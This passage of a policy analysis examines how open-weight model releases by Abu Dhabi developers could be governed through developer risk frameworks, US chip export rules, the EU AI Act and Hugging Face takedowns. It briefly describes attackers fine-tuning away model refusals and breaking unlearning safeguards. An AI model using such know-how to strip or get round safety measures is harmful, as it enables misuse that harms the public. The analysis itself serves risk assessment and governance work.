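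Reflection may soon face this problem, since it is already training a larger model that it also intends to publish. Its *frontier open intelligence* rejects "security through obscurity" and argues that safety should come from science done in the open. In it, the company explains why it wants to publish but doesn't specify at what point it would stop.

### Standards proposed for open releases

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, proposed more general rules in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide models into three zones:

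- Green: the risk is acceptable even after someone has modified the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users.
- Red: the model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm, so the developer suspends the release.

To place a model in a zone, the developer has to consider what skilled people could turn it into. Tse and colleagues say testing harmful fine-tuning is necessary before publication. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI had already run such tests in 2025, tuning open models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. The published results for Beam and K2 Horizon don't meet this standard.

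Most attackers wouldn't have to do the tuning themselves, because a professional team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

They accept marginal risk as one part of the assessment. A model well behind the best closed models needs only light testing, while one that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit. As with the Seoul commitments, a developer that stayed behind the best closed models might always qualify for lighter treatment, even with a dangerous model. The fixed red lines should catch such a model, but only if the light tests are good enough to detect its dangerous capability.

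Tse and colleagues also recognise that small risks add up over successive releases. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, but they don't propose a limit. A developer would also find this review hard to do alone, since most of the increase in risk might come from its rivals.

The safeguard they rate most highly is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models whose developers try to remove the knowledge afterwards. Researchers broke one removal method by training the model on ten unrelated examples. But filtering doesn't help if the user gives the model the missing information through a search tool.

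*Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of each release. Neither proposal is binding. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing, although it has helped write rules that could count against its own models.

### Meta's change of course

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, including the Llama 2 model that G42 adapted for Jais. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as Llama's successor and kept the weights private. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of high-risk biological requests, the highest rate among the 13 open models.

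The safety rules in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* could produce this pattern. Meta assigns a model a risk level before adding safeguards. It rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. Meta may deploy a High model only with safeguards that reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". To release the weights, Meta would need safeguards that users can't remove, and nobody has yet shown that such safeguards work reliably.

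But the same pattern could have a commercial explanation. A company can sell access to its strongest model and use a free smaller one to attract developers. Meta promises to share weights only where this is consistent with its framework, and reserves the right to consider other factors. It could therefore keep a model closed even if the model passed every safety test, so Muse Spark's private weights don't show that Meta found it dangerous.

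Meta's baseline is better than Reflection's in one respect. In its cyber scenarios, Meta considers whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so the baseline doesn't change when a rival publishes a stronger open model. One route to the top level, Critical, does require that the model "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall from Critical to High if rivals caught up, but it would still need strong safeguards.

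| Rules | What the developer compares the model with | What happens when rivals publish stronger open models |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | comparable open models | a more capable model can count as Limited |
| Meta, for its cyber scenarios | what attackers could do without frontier AI | the baseline stays the same |
| G42 | a fixed description of the dangerous ability | the threshold stays the same |
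| Tse and colleagues | closed frontier models, plus fixed red lines | the red lines stay the same |

Meta also specifies that its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, and that one of them decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. If Meta later decided to publish Muse Spark's weights, its rules would require an updated safety report. IFM has published no comparable procedure for K2.

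### Z.AI and the staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was concerned that the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. It first gave approved security partners controlled access, then expanded access to more users and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI.

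Staging gives testers a chance to find a dangerous ability while the company can still keep the weights private, and it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same model. But staging doesn't make the model less capable when it is published, as Epoch AI's later attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed.

The process also did not produce a model that consistently refuses such work. In Reflection's conversation tests, GLM-5.3 refused or redirected 65.2% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 71.7% for the older GLM-5.2 and 88.9% for Beam. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in biology and chemistry. Z.AI could argue that refusals are a poor safeguard for open weights, but it would then need other evidence that the release was safe.

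Z.AI's decision is the most useful precedent for a developer whose models are among the most capable open ones. Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights but still released them. By Epoch AI's October estimate, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model for cyber, so Z.AI could not have justified the release by pointing to an equally capable model that anyone could already download.

### Whether these cases apply to Abu Dhabi

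Commercial pressure affects Reflection much more than Abu Dhabi's state-backed developers. Reflection's backers include Nvidia, and it has held talks to raise $2.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). If its next model matched the best closed ones, investors might prefer that Reflection sell access to it, and the company could stop releasing weights for reasons unrelated to safety.

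An American official who wants an alternative to Chinese models has much the same reason to welcome Reflection's Beam as an official in Abu Dhabi has to welcome K2. The Straits Times describes Beam as a boost to American efforts to export AI, and Reflection took part in a US-brokered deal to build sovereign AI in South Korea. But Reflection's investors and customers could object to a dangerous release even if the US government favoured it. At TII, the Abu Dhabi government is both the owner and the source of funds.

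The tests would be the easiest part for IFM to adopt. It could hire Irregular or Gray Swan, run a larger uplift trial with a proper control group, and give foreign security teams early access, as Z.AI did. Testing with 20 volunteers and 50 hacking challenges costs little compared with training a 375-billion-parameter model.

IFM can already cite Beam as a comparison for its next model. If that model only matched Beam, IFM could make Reflection's argument just as justifiably. If it were far better than every open model at attacking networks, IFM would have to set its own limit, and Z.AI's example would support delaying publication but not refusing to publish.

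## What the United States could require

As of December 2026, US export rules do not specifically control the weights of AI models, but they do control the advanced chips used to train them. The Commerce Department could permit chip sales only to buyers that promise not to publish dangerous models. The July 2026 rule that eased chip sales to the UAE sets no condition on what a buyer may train or publish.

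The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It has the most power over a developer in Abu Dhabi while the developer still needs chips, and the least after the developer puts a model's weights online.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The United States has tried to control model weights once, through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have imposed the first American export controls on weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

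The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. None of Abu Dhabi's models came near that threshold. K2-V2, which took more training compute than any single K2 Horizon model, used about a sixteenth of that amount.

The rule also covered weights made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, American export law applies to something made abroad with certain American-controlled equipment. The version for weights, quoted in the National Law Review, covered models produced in a plant whose main equipment was controlled chips or computers. A data centre in Abu Dhabi full of Nvidia chips would have counted as one. If G42 had trained a large enough closed model there, it could have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country, even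 if no American had worked on the model.

The rule exempted published weights, however dangerous the model. Publishing a model could also have freed other companies' closed models from the control, because the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". If a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and MBZUAI then published a more advanced one trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the control would no longer have covered the company's model.

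This follows the logic of marginal risk, but the closed model might have been much better at cyberattacks than the published one, despite the smaller training run.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that none was coming and that the administration would focus on new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

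BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this removed both the control on weights and its extension to weights made abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept the matching foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS could therefore revive the same mechanism for weights without inventing a new kind of regulation.

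### Why posting weights avoids export control

The exemption for published weights follows an older principle that American export regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that are freely available to the public, for instance on a public website. This makes sense for a physics paper, because requiring a licence to send a copy to one country would be pointless if people there could read it online.

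The Diffusion Rule applied the same principle to AI. It did not control models whose weights are freely available to the public, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A lab that posts its weights for everyone therefore doesn't ordinarily need an American export licence for the posting or for each download.

The principle works badly for a dangerous model, because publishing the weights would itself do the damage. It would also have favoured reckless releases over careful ones. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could have needed licences to send a controlled model's weights to twelve trusted security companies in different countries as part of a staged release, but would have needed none to post them for the whole world.

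The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the rule that published material is exempt from export controls. In 2020 it made one for certain computer files used to make guns, so that they would stay controlled even if posted online. A similar exception for the weights of models above a dangerous capability level would give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) direct power over their publication.

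BIS could act quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts rules issued under it from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. The July 2026 rule on the UAE took effect the day BIS made it public. But a ban on posting weights would probably face a court challenge on free-speech grounds, and BIS would have to define a dangerous model precisely enough for a developer to know whether it had one.

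A condition on chip sales would avoid some of this difficulty. BIS already decides who may buy American hardware and on what terms, and the buyer would accept the terms before training began. If the buyer later published a model the terms forbade, the weights might be outside export control, but the buyer would still have broken its promise and could lose access to chips.

### From the Microsoft deal to the July 2026 rule

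Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with an assurance agreement, in which the two companies made promises to the American and Emirati governments about security and the responsible development of AI. Such an agreement can cover conduct that export rules do not, but TII and MBZUAI are not parties to this one. A promise to protect American technology also wouldn't necessarily stop G42 from publishing a model it had built itself.

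In May 2025, the two governments made a broader deal to cooperate on advanced technology and open a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The UAE committed to preventing the diversion or misuse of American technology. In export control, diversion means that goods sold to an approved buyer end up with someone else, such as a Chinese company.

The Trump administration also allowed some chip exports to the UAE in 2025. Morgan Lewis reports that earlier approvals came with requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and that some UAE companies built compliance systems to meet them. These requirements help protect chips, and perhaps unpublished weights, from theft, but they would not stop a developer from publishing the weights itself.

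The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), replaced case-by-case licences with a list of approved buyers. Buyers in the UAE who are not on the list still need a licence for advanced chips.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | no | excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
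| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | no | approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | no | no expiry date |
| MGX | yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | BIS judges each request separately |

The list doesn't name TII or MBZUAI. TII belongs to an Abu Dhabi government body and could argue that it is a government agency, but the exemption refers to agencies "of the UAE" and doesn't specify whether that includes agencies of a single emirate. MBZUAI has a weaker case because it is a state-funded university and the exemption excludes grantees.

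Either could apply for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can follow the rules and whether it has followed them before. These criteria are broad enough for the secretary to ask what the applicant intends to publish.

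IFM might also rent computers from Core42. The exemption requires every end user of the chips to be on the list, so IFM would need its own approval if BIS counts customers who rent computing time as end users. Otherwise, Core42 could use its approval to supply a developer that BIS had never examined.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 can keep their approval beyond 6 April 2027 by becoming American companies by that date or by applying to BIS for a new approval. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what it means to become an American company. G42 plans to become an American company mostly owned by American investors, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

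If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, Congress and American regulators would have authority over the company as well as the chips it buys. American courts could order its managers to hand over test results or stop a release. IFM and TII would still be outside that authority unless G42 also took control of their models.

If G42 applied for a new approval instead, BIS could make approval conditional on G42 keeping model weights private above the biological and cyber thresholds in its safety framework. G42 would find it hard to object, since its published framework already implies that it would do this. BIS could also bar G42 from supplying computing power for anyone else's release above those thresholds. This second condition would matter more, because it could cover IFM's releases.

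The deadline also falls around the time an open model might first match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, if open models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

American rules do restrict some uses of chips after delivery. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to or for companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. In a press release, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop these companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting American hardware in third countries.

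The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. TechCrunch calculated that this is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing its chips between buildings.

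At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could complete the two main stages of training for K2 Horizon's flagship in roughly three months. The rule therefore covers computing on the scale IFM needs, but only if a Chinese company is involved.

The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and obtain records of the data centre's checks on them, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses to provide the records, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use.

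The rule also applies to chips already in place. If an Abu Dhabi data centre bought its chips for local hospitals and later rented a thousand H100s to a Chinese company, it would need BIS's permission for the change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS could use the same approach to require permission before anyone trained a model above a certain size for public release.

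### Whether publishing counts as supplying China

BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that a licence may be necessary when a data centre serves a customer outside the restricted countries who is training models for a company in one of them, or "providing SI models to" such a company. The quoted phrase could matter a great deal to open-weight developers. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The rule uses the term even for software that recommends products to shoppers.

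Suppose IFM rents 2,000 H100s from Core42, trains a model and posts the weights, and a company in Beijing downloads them. On a literal reading, IFM has provided a model to a Chinese company. If BIS took this view, Core42's suppliers might need a licence whenever they knew the chips would be used to train a large open model.

BIS probably doesn't intend this. The rule restricts computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and a model published for everyone is not made for any one company. The rule is primarily aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A literal reading would also cover American developers that trained open models in foreign data centres, which would conflict with the US government's support for open models.

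The data centre's supplier would, however, need a licence if a Chinese company paid IFM to train a model on those 2,000 chips, even if IFM later published the weights.

The question is still open, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. IFM could ask for a clear exemption for published models. Someone worried about dangerous releases could ask BIS to cover published models explicitly, although a rule based on whether China receives the weights would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

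### A model trained in Abu Dhabi and posted on an American website

Suppose that in 2027 IFM trains a successor to K2 Horizon in a Core42 data centre in Abu Dhabi, on chips that Core42 bought with American approval. Staff in IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory prepare some of the data and test the model. IFM then posts the weights on a website owned by an American company. The model can break into well-defended networks, but IFM hasn't noticed.

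| Step | What the United States could do | Before or after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Core42 buys chips | refuse approval, or make it depend on a promise about weights | before |
| IFM trains the model in Abu Dhabi | act on a forbidden use of the chips | before, if BIS finds out |
| Staff in California work on the model | investigate the laboratory, and seek a court order covering its staff and any weights there | before |
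| IFM uploads the weights | ask the website to refuse them | before, if the website checks uploads |
| People download the weights | ask the website to remove them | after, and existing copies remain |
| IFM plans its next model | refuse chips to IFM and its suppliers | after |

At the first step, BIS has the legal power but probably no reason to use it. Core42's approval covers chips in general, and nobody knows yet what IFM will train on them, so a condition about dangerous models would have to be set before anyone had a particular model in mind.

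The training doesn't break the November rule, because no Chinese company is involved. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, but the officer's job is to stop goods from being diverted. An inspector could confirm that all the chips were in the right place without learning anything about the model running on them.

American authorities have direct jurisdiction over IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory. If the staff there have a copy of the weights, a court could order them not to release it, but IFM could still publish its copy in Abu Dhabi. The order would prevent release only if the California staff had the only copy or IFM chose to obey.

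The Diffusion Rule specifically addressed this kind of arrangement. According to Faegre Drinker, it included a warning for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign organisation and then hand over the weights. BIS worried that the subsidiary might pass the weights to its parent. The warning would not have covered training on Core42's machines in Abu Dhabi, but it would have mattered if the laboratory had rented computers in the United States.

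BIS can also restrict what Americans do, as well as what they export. Until July 2026, Americans needed permission to support certain missile projects in the UAE, for example by financing or servicing them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS could write a similar rule against helping to publish a model above a dangerous capability level. IFM's American staff would then have to stop work or report the problem, wherever the computers were. Non-American colleagues in Abu Dhabi could continue the work.

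The upload puts a file on an American company's computers, but it needs no export licence because the file is published information. The government could ask the company to refuse the upload, and in an emergency a court might order it to.

Once the model is published, BIS could add IFM to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. That would punish IFM and might deter TII from publishing a similar model. It would also make IFM's next model harder to train, but it would not affect copies of the one already published.

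The example does not describe K2 Horizon, which IFM may have trained in another country. Its developers trained the older K2-65B in Nvidia's cloud, and the early machines used for Jais were reportedly in the United States. Training in the United States would change the first two steps, because the chips would need no export licence and American authorities could act directly against the data centre.

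### Why Washington might not use these powers

The American government wants more open models, especially as alternatives to Chinese ones, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that it may want more American ones. It has set up a voluntary review of new AI models, but the review reportedly leaves out those with open weights. If a review had covered K2, American officials could have learned of any dangerous ability before its release.

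The United States could support American open models and still restrict a dangerous one from the Gulf. BIS already treats buyers differently by country and by company, so it could restrict Abu Dhabi's releases without restricting Reflection's. But other governments would see the double standard, and the UAE would have reason to complain if Reflection published a similar model a month later.

Washington also has a lot to lose from a dispute with Abu Dhabi. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in 2026 and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Commerce Department puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. No other Middle Eastern country, including Israel, has the trade status the UAE received in July, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

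American companies gain from the arrangement too. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) points out that the July rule creates revenue opportunities for them. Microsoft, OpenAI and others plan data centres in the UAE. If BIS cut off Core42 over a model, Nvidia would lose a customer, and American companies that had agreed to build with G42 could face delays.

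Critics also see a conflict of interest. In January 2025, investors including Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees G42, agreed to put $500 million into a cryptocurrency company started by President Trump's family. The White House denies any conflict. Even if the investment doesn't influence policy, it gives critics a reason to doubt a U.S. decision to allow a risky Emirati release.

The UAE could also respond to strict conditions by buying chips from China, but American export controls weaken that threat. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates those controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). A company that switched to Huawei could lose access to Nvidia's chips. The purchase would be especially hard to explain for G42, which hopes to become an American company.

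A narrow condition would also give the UAE little reason to switch. G42 could still train and sell access to any model, and publish the weights of all but the most dangerous ones. Abu Dhabi would be far more likely to resist if the United States demanded to approve every release.

The models' small size is a bigger problem for Washington than Huawei is. Refusing future chips would seriously hurt a developer that needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach the frontier, but one that already had a thousand H100s could train another model like K2 Horizon without buying more. If smaller models keep improving, IFM might reach a dangerous capability level on chips that BIS approved years earlier.

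Washington might therefore have more success asking Abu Dhabi to withhold a dangerous model than ordering it to. The officials there who could stop a release have spent years lobbying for chip access, which the release would put at risk. But American officials would need to know about the danger in time to ask, and the July rule doesn't require a chip buyer to test its models or report their capabilities.

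## What EU law and hosting platforms could do

The European Union can set conditions for offering a model to Europeans, though it doesn't control Abu Dhabi's supply of chips. If IFM trained a much larger successor to K2 Horizon, the EU AI Act would probably require IFM to notify the EU before training finished and to test the model for severe risks. The Act doesn't specifically forbid publishing a dangerous model's weights, and no EU order could retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could act faster than a government, but only on the copies they hold.

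### When the Act covers a foreign model

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the term in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) as normally covering models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. By the estimate used above, five of the six K2 Horizon models exceed that figure, while the smallest took about 3 × 10²² operations.

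Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, even for free. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public hub for direct download. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the hub. IFM therefore probably became a provider when it put K2 Horizon on Hugging Face. A public body can be a provider too, so state ownership wouldn't exempt TII.

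MBZUAI would have a weak argument that a free university model falls outside the Act, which covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". MBZUAI promoted K2 Horizon's flagship to businesses, and Amazon and Cerebras offer it to their customers. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on Hugging Face, does describe exemptions for models developed for research. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

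A developer can also release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use there. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider. IFM couldn't exclude EU use under an unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use anywhere.

The European Commission confirms that the Act's rules cover providers inside and outside the EU, so IFM's Paris office doesn't change whether the Act applies. The office could still help with enforcement by giving EU officials a local contact and perhaps assets from which to collect a fine. The Act also requires some foreign providers to appoint a legal representative, and IFM might base one at the office.

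### Which duties open-source models escape

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act exempts open-source models from three of the ordinary duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
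| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is foreign | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Notify the Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | no | no | yes |

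These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect. TII therefore has until that deadline for Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, while IFM had to comply from the day it released K2 Horizon.

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must also let people obtain, use, modify and share the model without paying. Apache 2.0 meets the licence condition. Falcon 180B's licence probably doesn't, because companies need separate permission to sell access to the model, and the Commission treats similar requirements as disqualifying.

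The Commission is more flexible about safety restrictions in licences than the Open Source Initiative. A licence can place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. TII could therefore ban weapons work without losing the exemptions. Its existing ban on disparaging others would be harder to defend as a safety measure.

Inception's registration requirement for the larger Jais 2 model is also a borderline case. The Commission allows user verification for security, but treats collecting personal data for other purposes as a form of payment. Jais 2 could still qualify if Inception used its list of downloaders only to investigate misuse, but probably not if Inception passed the list to G42's sales staff.

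The current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data even for an open-source model. This could be a problem for Jais 2, whose developers identify one of their main English datasets only as Corpus 3. IFM would have less trouble because it publishes most of its data.

The duties that remain for an ordinary open-source model don't cover weapons or cyberattacks. If K2 Horizon doesn't count as posing systemic risk, the Act doesn't require IFM to run the uplift tests missing from its report.

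### K2 Horizon and the systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk when a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. K2 Horizon's flagship took an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of that. Even the whole family's combined 9.2 × 10²⁴ would fall short, and the Commission would probably count each model separately because each had its own main training run.

The calculation covers reinforcement learning as well as training on a fixed set of data. A provider also has to count the training of any copies it later merges, such as the five specialised versions of IFM's flagship. It must include the computing power used to generate private training data, even for examples it discarded, but not the computing power used to generate publicly available data.

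IFM's openness therefore lowers its official total, but not by enough to matter here. If a model with 40 billion active parameters generated the K2 Horizon family's 10 trillion artificial tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would take around 8 × 10²³ operations. Adding all of them to the flagship's total would still leave it at about a third of the threshold, not counting operations spent on discarded examples.

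A developer also doesn't have to count the computing power used to train a teacher model, so IFM could stay below 10²⁵ even if its model learned dangerous abilities from a much stronger one.

The Commission can also designate such a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But someone would first have to notice the model's capabilities, and IFM could already have published the weights by then.

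### A successor with ten times the compute

A successor trained with ten times the compute of K2 Horizon's flagship would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they start the main training run. IFM would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would exceed the threshold, which could be months before anyone could download it. Neither Abu Dhabi's law on ATRC nor the American chip rules requires such early notice.

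IFM could try to show that the model was not as capable as the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's largest training compute estimate for any model is around twenty times the successor's total, so IFM might have a good case. It couldn't rely on safeguards such as refusal training, because the Commission does not accept them as a reason to remove the classification. IFM would have to comply with the extra duties while the Commission considered its arguments.

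If the Commission accepted those arguments, the extra duties would end. That would leave the same gap as the Seoul commitments do for a dangerous model that trails the best ones. The Commission could classify the model again if the facts changed or its impact became great enough, but until then IFM would have no duty under these rules to look for dangerous capabilities.

If the model kept its classification, IFM would have to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Before and after release, IFM would also have to reduce any systemic risks it found. If the tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks, the Commission could reasonably conclude that no available safeguard would survive publication of the weights. That conclusion would amount to a ban on publishing that model.

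IFM would remain responsible for the original model, but people who removed its refusals would usually not become providers themselves. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this successor, that threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than an attacker needs to remove refusals.

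### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It says it usually starts with informal talks and can use formal powers if those don't work. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine the provider. Refusing to supply information can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

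Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the strongest measures. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also make a provider's promises legally binding. If IFM offered to keep the weights of a finished but unpublished model private, the Commission could hold it to that offer, which would be much more useful than a recall.

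After IFM publishes a model, the Commission could use Article 93 to order a recall, which could require IFM to delete its own files and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model. European companies would then have good reason to stop using it. But the recall wouldn't remove copies that criminals had already downloaded. And because Article 93 applies to providers, the Commission couldn't use it to order Hugging Face to delete a file that IFM uploaded.

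The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A commercial group like G42 could therefore risk a larger fine than MBZUAI, which gives its models away. ATRC put $300 million into the Falcon Foundation, about seventeen times €15 million. A €15 million fine wouldn't deter a wealthy government that badly wanted to publish a model, and the EU might struggle to collect it in Abu Dhabi.

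Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so it is unclear whether they included an Abu Dhabi developer.

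Officials are also building secure environments to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Open models are easier to examine because officials can download them without the developer's cooperation, but criminals can download them the same day. The AI Office may also lack the staff to test many models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

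None of the three Abu Dhabi developers was listed as a signatory of the EU's code of practice in September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also lists xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act. They must show that they comply in some other way, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

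### How Hugging Face could remove a model

Hugging Face can remove a model or restrict access to it under its own terms, without a government order. Developers can also restrict downloads, as Inception did when it required registration for the larger Jais 2 model.

Hugging Face has blocked a model before, disabling downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had trained it on posts from a message board notorious for racism. A few answers were enough to reveal the problem, but a dangerous hacking ability might appear only when a skilled tester gave a model the right tools. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, so it would have to rely on warnings from developers, users or outside testers.

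Removing a model achieves little once copies have spread, as Meta found with LLaMA in 2023. Meta had given the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them as a torrent, which lets users download files from each other's computers. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, yet people kept sharing the model. A fully public release would spread even faster, because nobody would need to leak it.

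Removal would still slow the spread. Jais-2-8B-Chat had 13,406 downloads in a month, or about 450 a day. If a dangerous model were downloaded at the same rate and Hugging Face removed it after ten days, people would have downloaded it around 4,500 times. Anyone who wanted it later would have to find another copy and decide whether to trust it. Many casual users would give up, though a determined criminal would probably keep looking, and defenders would gain some time to repair their software.

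A fully open release is also spread over several sites. *K2-Horizon* links to weights and data on Hugging Face, code on GitHub and training logs on a site run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. If Hugging Face deleted the weights and data, the code and logs would stay online.

### What Nvidia's purchase changes

On 3 September 2026, the day IFM released K2 Horizon, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says that the site will remain open to the whole AI industry and that developers won't have to use Nvidia hardware (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*).

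The sale would let Nvidia decide whether to remove models, and Nvidia profits when more people run them. It also sells chips to Abu Dhabi, so a dispute over a K2 model could involve a customer. These interests would make Nvidia reluctant to remove a model based only on an uncertain warning.

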